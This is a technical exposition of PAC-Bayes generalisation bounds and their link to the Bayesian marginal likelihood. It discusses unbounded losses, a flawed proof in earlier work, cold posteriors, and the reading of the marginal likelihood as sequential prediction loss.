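The marginal likelihood leads to a guarantee about new data only if the term $\Psi(\lambda, n)$ is finite at $\lambda = n$. The guarantee ranks models in the same order as the marginal likelihood only if the upper limit on $\Psi$ is also the same for every model. Both conditions can fail in ordinary linear regression. Even when they hold, the bound stays above the true risk by an amount that does not shrink with more data.

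### A loss without an upper limit

One way to handle the unbounded negative log-likelihood is to keep the loss between $a$ and $b$. Germain and colleagues do this by giving zero prior weight to every parameter setting whose loss can leave that range. This works for classifiers whose predicted probabilities never fall below some floor, but not for regression with normal noise, where an outcome far from the prediction produces a huge loss under any setting. For such regression, one can instead crop the loss by replacing every value above $b$ with $b$. However, a bound on the cropped loss doesn't limit the rare very large losses, and the Gibbs posterior for a cropped loss is no longer exactly the Bayesian posterior.

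The alternative is to assume that large deviations are rare. Let

$$V(w, d) = R(w) + \log p(d \mid w)$$

be the amount by which the loss on a data point $d$ falls short of the risk. Large positive values of $V$ are the dangerous ones, since they make a parameter setting look better on the training data than it is. The loss is *sub-Gaussian* with variance factor $s^2$ if $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{uV}] \le u^2 s^2 / 2$ for every $u$, which means that $V$ has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $s^2$. It is *sub-gamma* with variance factor $s^2$ and scale $c$ if

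$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{uV}\big] \le \frac{u^2 s^2}{2(1 - cu)} \qquad \text{for } 0 < u < \tfrac1c .$$

This weaker condition allows heavier tails, such as those of a squared normal variable. Germain and colleagues take the expectation over both a random data point and a random draw of $w$ from the prior. Their Corollary 5 states that if the loss is sub-gamma with $c < 1$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every $q$,

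$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\hat R(w)] + \frac1n\Big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log\tfrac1\delta\Big] + \frac{s^2}{2(1-c)} .$$

With the Bayesian posterior as $q$, the right-hand side becomes $\frac{s^2}{2(1-c)} - \frac1n \log(Z\delta)$, which is the basis of their result on model selection.

The proof of this corollary is wrong, as Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020) in *PAC$^m$-Bayes* point out. The difficulty is that all $n$ data points share one draw of $w$. Once $w$ is fixed the points are independent, so with $g(w) = \mathbb{E}_d[e^{V(w,d)}]$ the correct expression is

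$$\Psi(n, n) = \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[g(w)^n\big].$$

The proof uses $n \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}[g(w)]$ instead, as if $w$ were drawn again for each data point. The average of an $n$-th power is never smaller than the $n$-th power of the average, so this expression can understate $\Psi$.

In the two-point example the error is infinite. If future observations are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, a short calculation gives

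$$g(w) = \frac{e^{1/2}}{\sqrt2}\, e^{(w - \mu)^2/4}.$$

Under a normal prior of variance $t$, the average of $g(w)^n$ is infinite when $nt \ge 2$, because $g(w)^n$ then grows at least as fast as the prior density falls. With two observations, the theorem therefore gives no guarantee for either the narrow prior ($t = 1$) or the diffuse one ($t = 100$), although both marginal likelihoods are correct.

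Morningstar and colleagues repair the sub-Gaussian version by requiring the condition to hold for each parameter setting separately, with one $s^2$ large enough for all of them. Then $\Psi(n,n)$ is at most $ns^2/2$, and the bound holds with constant $s^2/2$. The same change repairs the sub-gamma version. In the two-point example, this repair requires a prior of limited range because $g(w)$ grows without limit. If the prior gives no weight to settings more than 2 away from $\mu$, then $\log g(w)$ is at most 1.15, and the bound exceeds $-\frac1n\log(Z\delta)$ by at most that amount.

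### The gap that more data does not close

Even the repaired bound never converges to the true risk. For a sub-Gaussian loss, the term from $\Psi$ is $\lambda s^2 / 2n$, and the complexity term is $(\mathrm{KL} + \log\frac1\delta)/\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ increases the term from $\Psi$ and reduces the complexity term. At $\lambda = n$, where the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior, the term from $\Psi$ stays at $s^2/2$ regardless of the amount of data.

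Corollary 2, the version for bounded losses, behaves in the same way. Suppose the loss lies between 1 and 4, $\delta$ is 0.05, and a model's negative log marginal likelihood is 1.5 per data point. With 1,000 data points the bound is

$$1 + \frac{3}{1 - e^{-3}}\Big[1 - e^{1 - 1.5}\cdot 0.05^{1/1000}\Big] \approx 2.25 .$$

If the number of data points grows without limit and the 1.5 stays the same, the bound falls only to 2.24, so almost all of its excess over 1.5 remains.

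With $\lambda = \sqrt n$ the gap does vanish as $n$ grows, because for a loss between $a$ and $b$ every term in the bound except the training loss is divided by $\sqrt n$. But the distribution that minimises this bound is proportional to $p(w)\, p(D \mid w)^{1/\sqrt n}$, in which 10,000 data points count for only as much as 100 would under Bayes' rule. This is a *tempered posterior*, which uses a power of the likelihood in place of the likelihood itself, so its normalising constant is not the marginal likelihood.

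*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) has a simple bound that makes the trade-off explicit. For a non-negative loss whose mean square is at most $M$ under every parameter setting, the expected risk exceeds the training loss by at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M}{2n}.$$

If the numerator is 20, $M$ is 2 and there are 10,000 data points, this comes to 1.002 at $\lambda = n$. The lowest value is 0.089, at a $\lambda$ of about 447. The user must fix $\lambda$ in advance, but even a rough guess at the best $\lambda$ gives a far lower result than $\lambda = n$.

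The Bayesian posterior may still generalise well. The bound holds for every $q$, so it can be evaluated for the ordinary Bayesian posterior with a smaller $\lambda$, and the guarantee may then converge. But two models with the same marginal likelihood can then have different bounds, because the fit term and the KL divergence add up to $-\log Z$ only at $\lambda = n$.

### Three bounds on one regression problem

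Germain and colleagues compared their bounds on simulated data with 20 standard normal inputs, a true weight vector $w^*$ of length 1/2 and a noise variance of 1/9. Their model had a normal prior with variance 1/100 on each weight and assumed a noise variance of 2. They varied the number of training points from 10 to a million and used $\delta = 0.05$. They calculated $s^2 \approx 0.280$ and $c \approx 0.005$, which gives a constant gap of 0.14. They evaluated the other two bounds, which need a bounded loss, on a loss cropped to between 1 and 4.

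The sub-gamma bound was the lowest up to a million data points. Corollary 2 gave higher values, with a similar permanent gap from the true loss. The bound with $\lambda = \sqrt n$ converged to the true loss but became useful only at around 100,000 points. A fourth bound, for bounded losses with $\lambda = n$, fell from 6.4 at 10 points to 5.8 at a million. The sharp form of Hoeffding's lemma reduces a constant in that bound from 4.5 to 1.125, which would lower its values by about 3.4. Germain and colleagues add that other parameter values can change this comparison, since a large $s$ weakens the sub-gamma bound and a wide range from $a$ to $b$ weakens the others.

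A gap of 0.14 is large for this problem. The true weights have a risk of 1.29, while a model with every weight set to zero has a risk of 1.36. Learning can lower the risk by only about 0.06, so even the lowest of these bounds cannot show that the fitted model has learned anything.

The sub-gamma curve also depends on the faulty step in the proof. With a normal prior on the weights, $\Psi(n,n)$ is infinite once $n$ exceeds $1/c = 200$, so the theorem does not support the curve for most of the range from 10 to a million. In this case, the problem is easy to fix by excluding weight vectors longer than 1 from the prior. This removes almost none of the prior's probability, and the gap is then at most 0.20 for any number of points.

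Shalaeva and colleagues improved the linear-regression bound in 2019. They restated the earlier result, for the squared loss, only for $\lambda$ below $1/c$, and observed that it fails to converge for any choice of $\lambda$. The earlier derivation had discarded the training loss when it bounded $\Psi$, and with it the benefit of a larger sample. They kept it and found the exact value

$$\Psi(\lambda, n) = \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[\frac{e^{\lambda v(w)}}{\big(1 + 2\lambda v(w)/n\big)^{n/2}}\right],$$

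where $v(w)$ is the expected squared error of the weights $w$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the denominator approaches the numerator as $n$ grows, so $\Psi$ goes to zero. The new bound is always at least as tight as the old one.

To make the complexity term vanish as well, $\lambda$ must grow with $n$. Shalaeva and colleagues suggest $\lambda = n^{1/d} \log(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, a million data points and $\delta = 0.05$, this $\lambda$ is only about 6, far from the Bayesian scale. Under a normal prior, the exact expression is still infinite for any $\lambda$ above $1/c$, because the numerator contains the exponential of a squared distance, which outgrows the prior's decay, and the denominator grows too slowly to compensate. The convergence result therefore needs a prior with a limited range or thinner tails than a normal distribution.

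The bound also extends to training points that depend on one another, as in a time series. $\Psi$ may then approach a positive constant instead of zero, and the constant is larger when the dependence is stronger.

### Models with different constants

Corollary 6 ranks models by marginal likelihood because it gives every model the same $s^2$ and $c$. In linear regression these constants differ from one prior to the next. If the inputs have variance $\sigma_x^2$, the true noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, and a model has prior variance $\sigma_\pi^2$ and assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$, Germain and colleagues obtain

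$$c = \frac{\sigma_x^2 \sigma_\pi^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[\sigma_x^2\big(d\,\sigma_\pi^2 + \|w^*\|^2\big) + \sigma_e^2(1 - c)\Big].$$

Both increase with the prior variance, and $s^2$ also increases with the number of inputs. People use the marginal likelihood to compare models that differ in these two features.

Suppose we compare prior variances of 0.01 and 0.0001 on the 20-input problem with a million data points. The narrower prior is a poor choice because weights drawn from it are typically about a tenth the size of the true ones. The wider prior's log marginal likelihood is higher by about 1,170, which is overwhelming evidence in its favor. But that difference is only 0.0012 per data point, while the constant term is 0.14 for the wider prior and 0.09 for the narrower one. If each model has its own constants, the formula therefore ranks the narrower prior first.

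A difference in range has the same effect on Corollary 2. The model above, with a negative log marginal likelihood of 1.5 per point and losses between 1 and 4, has a bound of 2.25, but a model with a worse value, 1.6, and losses between 1 and 3 has a bound of 2.05.

Using the largest constants in the collection for every model restores the agreement. Each bound remains valid, and the bounds again rank the models in the same order as the marginal likelihoods. However, the other models' bounds become looser than necessary, so someone who wants the best guarantee has no reason to do this. The equivalence therefore holds for a version of the bound that deliberately uses the same constants for every model.

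Users also cannot determine the constants from the data, because the constants depend on $w^*$ and the true noise. Mattei notes that the validity of the sub-gamma assumption depends on the true distribution. In practice, one has to assume upper limits on the constants.

Later work makes more use of model-specific constants. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives separate values of $s^2$ and $c$ for ordinary data and for inputs that an adversary has altered, and larger values again weaken the bounds. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) lets the corresponding constant depend on the prior's standard deviation. Near the best choice of prior, this constant is much smaller than the ones in two earlier bounds that ignore the prior. The bound is tighter because the constant can differ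 between models, but the ranking result needs it to be the same for all of them.

### Tuning the prior on the training data

Corollary 6, with its extra $(\log L)/n$ term for $L$ models, also requires the user to list the models before seeing the data. Many practitioners instead treat the prior variance as continuous and adjust it by gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood. The set of candidates is then infinite, and the single-model bound is not guaranteed to hold when it is computed from the highest marginal likelihood.

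A grid solves the problem when there are few quantities to tune. If a model has three hyperparameters (settings, such as the prior variance, that stay fixed while the parameters vary) and the user allows 1,000 values for each, the grid has a billion points. The logarithm of that number, $\log 10^9$, is 20.7, which adds 0.002 to the bound when there are 10,000 data points. The user may still search by gradient, as long as the final choice is a point on the grid. But the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of hyperparameters. With as many hyperparameters as data points and only 10 values for each, it adds 2.3 per data point, enough to make most bounds useless.

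Using a *hyperprior*, a prior distribution over the hyperparameters, avoids the grid. Germain and colleagues' bound then contains the marginal likelihood averaged over the hyperprior, in the same way that it can be averaged over a list of models.

This does not cover a single tuned value, because one point has probability zero under a continuous hyperprior and its divergence is infinite. A small interval around it has a finite divergence. If the hyperprior is uniform on the logarithm of the prior variance over six orders of magnitude, an interval of 10% on either side of the tuned value has a divergence of about 4.2, which is again divided by the number of data points. But the constants $s^2$ and $c$ must hold across the hyperprior's whole range. Since they increase with the prior variance, a wide range makes the constant gap large.

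### Letting the data choose $\lambda$

The same restriction applies to $\lambda$, whose best value depends on the training loss and the KL divergence. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, note that some earlier papers optimised $\lambda$ after seeing the data without accounting for the choice, which invalidated their bounds.

For losses between 0 and 1, Catoni's bound, which underlies Corollary 2, holds for all $\lambda$ at once if we replace $\log(1/\delta)$ with a slightly larger term. The increase is at most $\log(2 + \sqrt{2n})$, which for 1,000 data points is 3.8, or 0.004 per point.

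Choosing the best $\lambda$ can tighten the bound considerably. Suppose the loss lies between 1 and 4, the posterior's average training loss is 1.6, there are 1,000 data points, and the KL divergence and the confidence term sum to 10. For this posterior, the bound is 2.44 at the Bayesian scale $\lambda = n$ and 1.78 at the best scale, where $\lambda$ is about $0.11n$. The distribution that minimises the new bound is still a Gibbs posterior, but its $\lambda$ depends on the data and equals the Bayesian value $n$ only by coincidence.

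Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues obtain a similar result for unbounded losses. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with factor $s^2$ under every parameter setting, and the KL divergence is at most $n$, their bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\hat R(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\big(\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log(en/\delta)\big)}{n}} .$$

With $s^2 = 0.28$, a million data points, a divergence of 50 and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.006, compared with a constant of 0.14 at the Bayesian scale. This bound has no permanent gap, but its KL divergence is under a square root, as in McAllester's bound, so the marginal likelihood no longer determines the ranking. The same paper also proves a bound for losses that only have a finite mean square.

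Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024) likewise optimise the free parameter exactly in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) requires only that the loss have an upper limit at each parameter setting, and this limit may differ between settings. This condition holds for many regression losses when the data come from a bounded region.

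Another approach is to bound how much worse a predictor is than the best available one, instead of bounding its total risk. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this to regression functions with values between $-B$ and $B$ and noise that is sub-Gaussian with factor $\sigma^2$. The quantity that takes the place of $s^2$ is then proportional to the predictor's excess risk, so it shrinks as the predictor approaches the best one. This permits $\lambda = \omega n$ with a fixed $\omega$ and no permanent gap, provided that

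$$\omega\,(2\sigma^2 + 16B^2) < 1 .$$

For the squared loss, Bayes' rule with noise variance $\sigma^2$ corresponds to $\omega = 1/(2\sigma^2)$, which makes the left-hand side $1 + 8B^2/\sigma^2$. This is always above 1, so the condition rules out giving the data their full Bayesian weight, though it allows a fixed fraction of it. A sharper estimate might relax the condition.

*Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) instead reduces the complexity term by measuring the posterior's divergence from a prior that favours low-risk functions. It estimates this prior from the data.

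As of 2026, PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses can converge to the true risk under reasonable assumptions, both for the Bayesian posterior and for other posteriors. However, the bounds that converge depend on more than the marginal likelihood.

### Bounding the averaged prediction

All of these bounds concern the Gibbs predictor and cover the Bayesian model average only indirectly. Morningstar and colleagues bound the average more directly. Their objective scores the averaged prediction of $m$ independent draws,

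$$-\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{w_1, \dots, w_m \sim q}\left[\log \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m p(d_i \mid w_j)\right] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}{\beta n},$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the data, like $\lambda/n$ before. With $m = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ this is the familiar objective that the Bayesian posterior minimises. As $m$ grows, the first term falls towards the training loss of the full average. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a second draw lowers the expected loss from 1.20 to 0.95, and the limit is 0.69.

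The change matters most when no single parameter setting describes the data, which statisticians call *misspecification*. Morningstar and colleagues fitted a normal distribution of fixed variance 1 to five points from a mixture of two widely separated normal distributions. The posterior predictive distribution from Bayes' rule had a KL divergence of 9.6 bits from the truth. With infinite data, the divergence would have been 10.0 bits, because the posterior would concentrate on the single best mean, which lies between the two peaks. The new objective, with $m$ taken to infinity, gave a divergence of 0.38 bits by spreading the posterior over both peaks.

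The same pattern appeared in small neural networks trained on 10,000 points, each built on a wrong assumption about the noise or the shape of the data. The table lists the KL divergence from the true predictive distribution to the fitted one.

| Data | Standard objective ($m = 1$) | Averaged objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sine curve with underestimated noise | 46.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 20.33 | 0.03 |
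| Mixture of two curves | 14.21 | 0.15 |

Morningstar and colleagues chose these problems to expose misspecification, so the size of the improvement is not typical. When a single parameter setting describes the data, the best Gibbs predictor and the best average have the same risk. On a more realistic task, predicting the bottom half of an image from the top half, performance improved rapidly with $m$ and then levelled off or declined.

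The averaged objective is more useful for training than for certifying a model. The term that replaces $\Psi$ in the bound is at most

$$\tfrac12 s^2 \beta m + \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\beta m}\Big)\log m ,$$

which increases with $m$. With $s^2 = 0.28$ and $\beta = 1$, it rises from 0.14 for one draw to 3.9 for ten. So while the objective moves closer to the loss that Bayesians care about, the proven guarantee can become weaker. For $m$ above 1, the minimum is also no longer $-\log Z$, and a ranking by this objective may differ from a ranking by marginal likelihood.

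### Tempered and cold posteriors

Misspecification is also why Grünwald proposed learning rates below the Bayesian value of 1. His Safe Bayesian algorithm chooses the rate from the data, using a criterion that involves the difference between the expected loss of a random draw from the posterior and the loss of a suitable average over draws. A persistently large difference suggests that the posterior is mixing settings that are each wrong in a different way, and a lower rate keeps it from concentrating too fast. The convergent PAC-Bayes bounds also favour a $\lambda$ below $n$, because they guard against training losses that are low by chance.

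In experiments with neural networks, a posterior more concentrated than the Bayesian one often predicts better. The tempered posterior at temperature $T$ is proportional to $p(w)\, p(D \mid w)^{1/T}$, which corresponds to $\lambda = n/T$. A *cold posterior* has $T$ below 1 and also raises the prior to the power $1/T$. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) reviews a series of studies in which cold posteriors predicted better than the Bayesian posterior. The proposed explanations include a wrong likelihood, an unsuitable prior, artificially enlarged training sets, and errors in approximating the posterior.

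To separate two of these, Cheng and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets with four families of priors, several approximation methods and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The results depended heavily on the approximation method and little on the prior family. Methods that treat all parameters as independent benefited markedly from cooling, while results for the Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted at one peak of the posterior) varied. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from correcting the approximation and is little evidence about the exact posterior. The experiment covered only simple priors with fixed settings, and it did not test temperatures above 1, the direction that Grünwald's argument supports.

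*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) supports this reading with an exactly solvable case. When the true posterior is a multivariate normal distribution, an approximation that treats the parameters as independent can make the predictions too uncertain, and a suitable temperature below 1 recovers the exact predictive distribution. Cooling the prior and likelihood together leaves the posterior mean unchanged, whereas tempering only the likelihood shifts it.

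In PAC-Bayes terms, a cold posterior corresponds to a different model, because it raises the prior as well as the likelihood to the power $1/T$. For a normal prior, this multiplies the variance by $T$. A cold posterior with $T = 0.1$ is therefore the Gibbs posterior for $\lambda = 10n$ and a prior with a tenth of the original variance. For a sub-Gaussian loss, the bound that this distribution minimises has a constant term of $5s^2$, ten times its value at the Bayesian scale, $\lambda = n$.

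## How is the marginal likelihood a sum of prediction losses?

The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each data point, given only the points before it. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and needs no assumptions about the loss, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound needs them to connect the marginal likelihood to new data.

The probability of several outcomes together is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If $d_{<i}$ stands for the points before the $i$-th, then

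$$p(D \mid M) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(d_i \mid d_{<i}, M), \qquad -\log p(D \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(d_i \mid d_{<i}, M).$$

Each factor is the prediction of a Bayesian model average. Martin and Hong (2012), in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*, show this by removing data points from the end. If the points are independent once $w$ is fixed, then

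$$\int p(d_n \mid w) \prod_{i<n} p(d_i \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw = \int p(d_n \mid w)\, p(w \mid d_{<n})\, dw \cdot \int \prod_{i<n} p(d_i \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw,$$

because the prior times the likelihood of the first $n-1$ points equals their posterior times their marginal likelihood. The first integral on the right is the prediction for $d_n$. The second is the marginal likelihood of a dataset with one point fewer, so the same step applies again until no data are left.

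The term $-\log p(d_i \mid d_{<i}, M)$ is the *sequential prediction loss* on point $i$. In the two-point example with prior variance 1, the prediction for the first observation is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, half of it from the prior and half from the noise. The observed value of 2 gives a loss of $\frac12 \log 4\pi + 1 = 2.2655$. The posterior then has mean 1 and variance 1/2, so the prediction for the second observation has mean 1 and variance 3/2, and the loss is $\frac12 \log 3\pi + \frac13 = 1.4550$. The sum is

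$$2.2655 + 1.4550 = 3.7205,$$

the same total as the fit term of 2.6157 plus the KL divergence of 1.1049.

### The order of the data

The individual losses depend on the order of the observations. Suppose the second observation had been 1 instead of 2. The losses would be 2.2655 for the 2 and then 1.1217 for the 1. In the opposite order, they would be 1.5155 for the 1 and then 1.8717 for the 2. Each value has a smaller loss when it comes second, but the losses add up to 3.3872 in either order.

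Statisticians call a model *exchangeable* if it gives a dataset the same probability in every order. Any model whose data points are independent and identically distributed given $w$ is exchangeable. A model of a time series usually isn't, because each value depends on the one before. The chain rule still holds for the series in its observed order, but shuffling the values would change their probability.

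Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that this scoring rule is essentially the only one whose total does not depend on the order of the data. Their proof doesn't assume that the model is true. They consider scores that average some continuous, decreasing function of the loss over the current posterior and then take the logarithm. For such scores to add up to the score of the whole dataset, for any data and any prior, the function must be the likelihood. If the loss is not a negative log-likelihood, the function must instead be the exponential of minus the scaled loss, which is also used to update the posterior.

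### Why the two ways of splitting the total agree

The fit term of 2.6157 is the expected loss of a single parameter setting drawn from the final posterior, while the sequential losses are those of a predictor that averages over parameters. For the same posterior, the averaged predictor's loss is never higher than the expected loss of a single draw, so it may seem odd that one number describes both.

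The two calculations use different posteriors. The final posterior is conditioned on both observations, so parameters drawn from it fit those observations too well, and the KL divergence corrects for this. Each sequential prediction is made without the observation it is scored on, so it needs no correction.

One can follow the exchange a point at a time by applying the earlier identity to a single observation, with the current posterior in the role of the prior:

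$$-\log p(d_i \mid d_{<i}) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid d_{\le i})}\big[-\log p(d_i \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(w \mid d_{\le i}) \,\|\, p(w \mid d_{<i})\big).$$

The loss of the average is the expected loss of a draw from the posterior *after* the update, plus the divergence between the new posterior and the old one. For the first observation in the example, this gives $1.6689 + 0.5966 = 2.2655$, and for the second $1.3078 + 0.1472 = 1.4550$. The second observation moves the posterior much less than the first. (If one scores each point with a draw from the posterior *before* the update, the expected total is too high, which is why such draws give only a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.)

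### The area under the learning curve

The identity holds for any dataset, however it arose. If the points are i.i.d. draws from a distribution $P$, the sum also has a meaning for new data. When the model predicts $d_i$ from the $i-1$ earlier points, $d_i$ is a fresh draw from $P$, so the expected loss is a generalisation risk. Let $R_i$ be the risk of the Bayesian model average after $i$ training points, averaged over possible training sets. Then

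$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[-\log p(D \mid M)\big] = R_0 + R_1 + \dots + R_{n-1}.$$

A plot of $R_i$ against $i$ is a *learning curve*, and this sum is the area under it. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) uses this area to connect the marginal likelihood with training speed, which it defines as the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior.

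Dividing the area by $n$ gives the average risk during learning. But someone about to use the fitted model wants to know $R_n$, the risk after all the data, which the area does not include. The two priors in the small example show how much the difference can matter. The table gives their risks when future observations have mean $\mu = 2$.

| Training points | Narrow prior ($t = 1$) | Diffuse prior ($t = 100$) |
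|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.516 | 3.251 |
| 1 | 1.872 | 1.761 |
| 2 | 1.688 | 1.620 |
| Expected $-\log p(D \mid M)$ for two points | 4.387 | 5.012 |

The diffuse prior predicts better from the second observation on, but these gains never offset its larger loss on the first. Its expected total loss is higher than the narrow prior's by 0.74 after one observation and 0.62 after two, and the gap levels off at about 0.32. So the marginal likelihood favours the narrow prior on average at every sample size. With $\mu = 0$, the narrow prior also has the lower risk throughout, so the two criteria agree.

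*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) shows a similar effect on the text of Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. It compares two models that predict each character of the book, one from the preceding character and the other from the preceding two. The two-character model has many more probabilities to learn, and over roughly the first 100,000 characters its total loss was about 40,000 bits higher, where a bit is a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. After that it predicted better, but the two total losses did not become equal until about 310,000 characters. For the roughly 210,000 characters in between, the one-character model still had the higher marginal likelihood, although it had become the worse predictor.

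Van Erven and colleagues call this the *catch-up phenomenon*. They acknowledge that both models are crude, but argue that the pattern is common because simple models often predict better on small samples and complex ones on large samples. To address it, they put a prior on sequences of models, so that the predictor can start with the simple model and switch to the complex one. On the novel, this predictor switched almost as soon as the two-character model began to predict better.

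Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, notes that the marginal likelihood per data point and the loss on individual new points converge to the same value as the amount of data goes to infinity. Before that, they can rank models in opposite orders, for example if the models whose priors suit the data best are also furthest from the truth. Kirsch adds that this "low-data regime" can still contain a lot of data.

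### Forecasts and code lengths

In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), the statistician A. P. Dawid based a general approach to statistics on sequential prediction. He called it *prequential*, combining "predictive" and "sequential". A prequential analysis judges a method by comparing its one-step-ahead forecasts with the outcomes. It doesn't assume that any of the models is true, and the forecasts can come from any method, Bayesian or not.

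The information theorist Jorma Rissanen reached the same sum through data compression. His *minimum description length* principle, introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data. As Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, an efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$, so the length of a coded dataset is the total log loss from predicting its points one at a time.

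*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the procedure. The sender encodes the first outcome using the initial model's prediction, updates the model, encodes the second outcome with the new prediction, and so on. A receiver who starts with the same model can decode each outcome and make the same update, so the sender never has to transmit the parameters.

Suppose the data are coin tosses, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads. The Bayesian prediction is then Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts so far. The sequence tails, tails, heads has probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac14 = \frac1{12}$, which gives a code length of 3.58 bits, slightly more than the 3 bits needed to record each toss with one bit. Three tails in a row would take only 2 bits. A predictor that used only the observed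 frequencies would give heads a probability of zero after two tails, so its code length for the first sequence would be infinite.

Minimum description length also has an older, two-part form, in which the sender first describes a parameter setting and then uses it to describe the data. This resembles the split into a KL divergence and a fit term. Grünwald objects that the length of the first part depends on a somewhat arbitrary code for the parameters. The sequential code has no first part, although its Bayesian version still needs a prior.

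For many standard models with $k$ parameters, the Bayesian code is longer than the code for the best-fitting setting by about $\frac k2 \log n$, plus terms that don't grow with $n$. The loss on the $i$-th prediction is therefore roughly $k/(2i)$ higher than it would be with the best-fitting setting. Since $\log 100$ is half of $\log 10{,}000$, the first 100 of 10,000 data points account for about half of the $\frac k2 \log n$ term. Differences in complexity between models therefore disproportionately affect the losses on early predictions.

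*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies the coding view to neural networks. It estimates the description length of a trained network as the area between the learning curve and its final loss. Calculating this exactly would require training a network from scratch for every added data point, so in practice one adds the data in blocks.

### From a running total to a bound on risk

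Each sequential loss comes from a point that the predictor had not yet used, so it is an unbiased estimate of that predictor's risk, unlike the training loss. *Online-to-batch conversion* turns a series of such losses into a bound on risk. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2001) gave early such bounds for arbitrary online algorithms in *On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms*. In density estimation, the idea goes back at least to Yang and Barron (1999), according to *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024).

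For a Bayesian model, one keeps all $n$ predictive distributions, from the one based on the prior alone to the one based on $n-1$ points, and predicts new data with their average,

$$\bar p(d) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(d \mid d_{<i}, M).$$

Because $-\log$ is convex, the risk of $\bar p$ is at most the average of the $n$ risks. The expected risk of $\bar p$ is therefore at most the expected negative log marginal likelihood divided by $n$.

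A guarantee for a single dataset also has to allow for chance. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, gives a bound from 2004 for convex losses of at most 1. After rescaling it for a negative log-likelihood between $a$ and $b$, we get, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R(\bar p) \le -\frac1n \log p(D \mid M) + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

In the earlier example for Corollary 2, with 1,000 data points, the PAC-Bayes bound was 2.25, and the new bound is 1.73. With a million points and the same average sequential loss, the new bound falls to 1.51, while the PAC-Bayes bound falls only to 2.24.

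This guarantee also ranks models by marginal likelihood if they share the same $a$ and $b$, and it has no permanent gap. However, it applies only to $\bar p$, which gives the prediction from the prior alone the same weight as the prediction from $n-1$ points. Few people would use $\bar p$ when they have the full posterior, whose predictions the bound does not cover. Martin and Hong cite an argument by Walker that the prior would have to be "rather strange" for those predictions not to converge at the same rate. Van Erven and colleagues report a slightly weaker general result. If the average risk converges at some rate, the risk can still exceed that rate at individual sample sizes, but these must lie further and further apart.

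The square-root term can be improved when the predictor is compared with the best setting in hindsight. A predictor's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best setting. With a uniform prior over $K$ settings, the Bayesian predictor's regret is at most $\log K$ on any data sequence, because the marginal likelihood includes $1/K$ of the best setting's likelihood. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) shows that an online algorithm with regret $\log K$ gives an expected risk within $(\log K)/n$ of the best setting's, which is 0.007 for $K = 1{,}000$ settings and $n = 1{,}000$ data points.

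Researchers modify the predictor to make such a rate hold with high probability. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) does this for a class of losses whose differences are bounded. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) adapts the argument to the log loss and a finite list of distributions. Its predictor weights each candidate by how well an equal mixture of that candidate and the current prediction would have done, so the total loss is no longer exactly the negative log marginal likelihood.

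PAC-Bayes theory instead corrects the training loss of the finished posterior. Its guarantee holds for every posterior, while online-to-batch conversion gives one only for a predictor built from the sequence of predictions.

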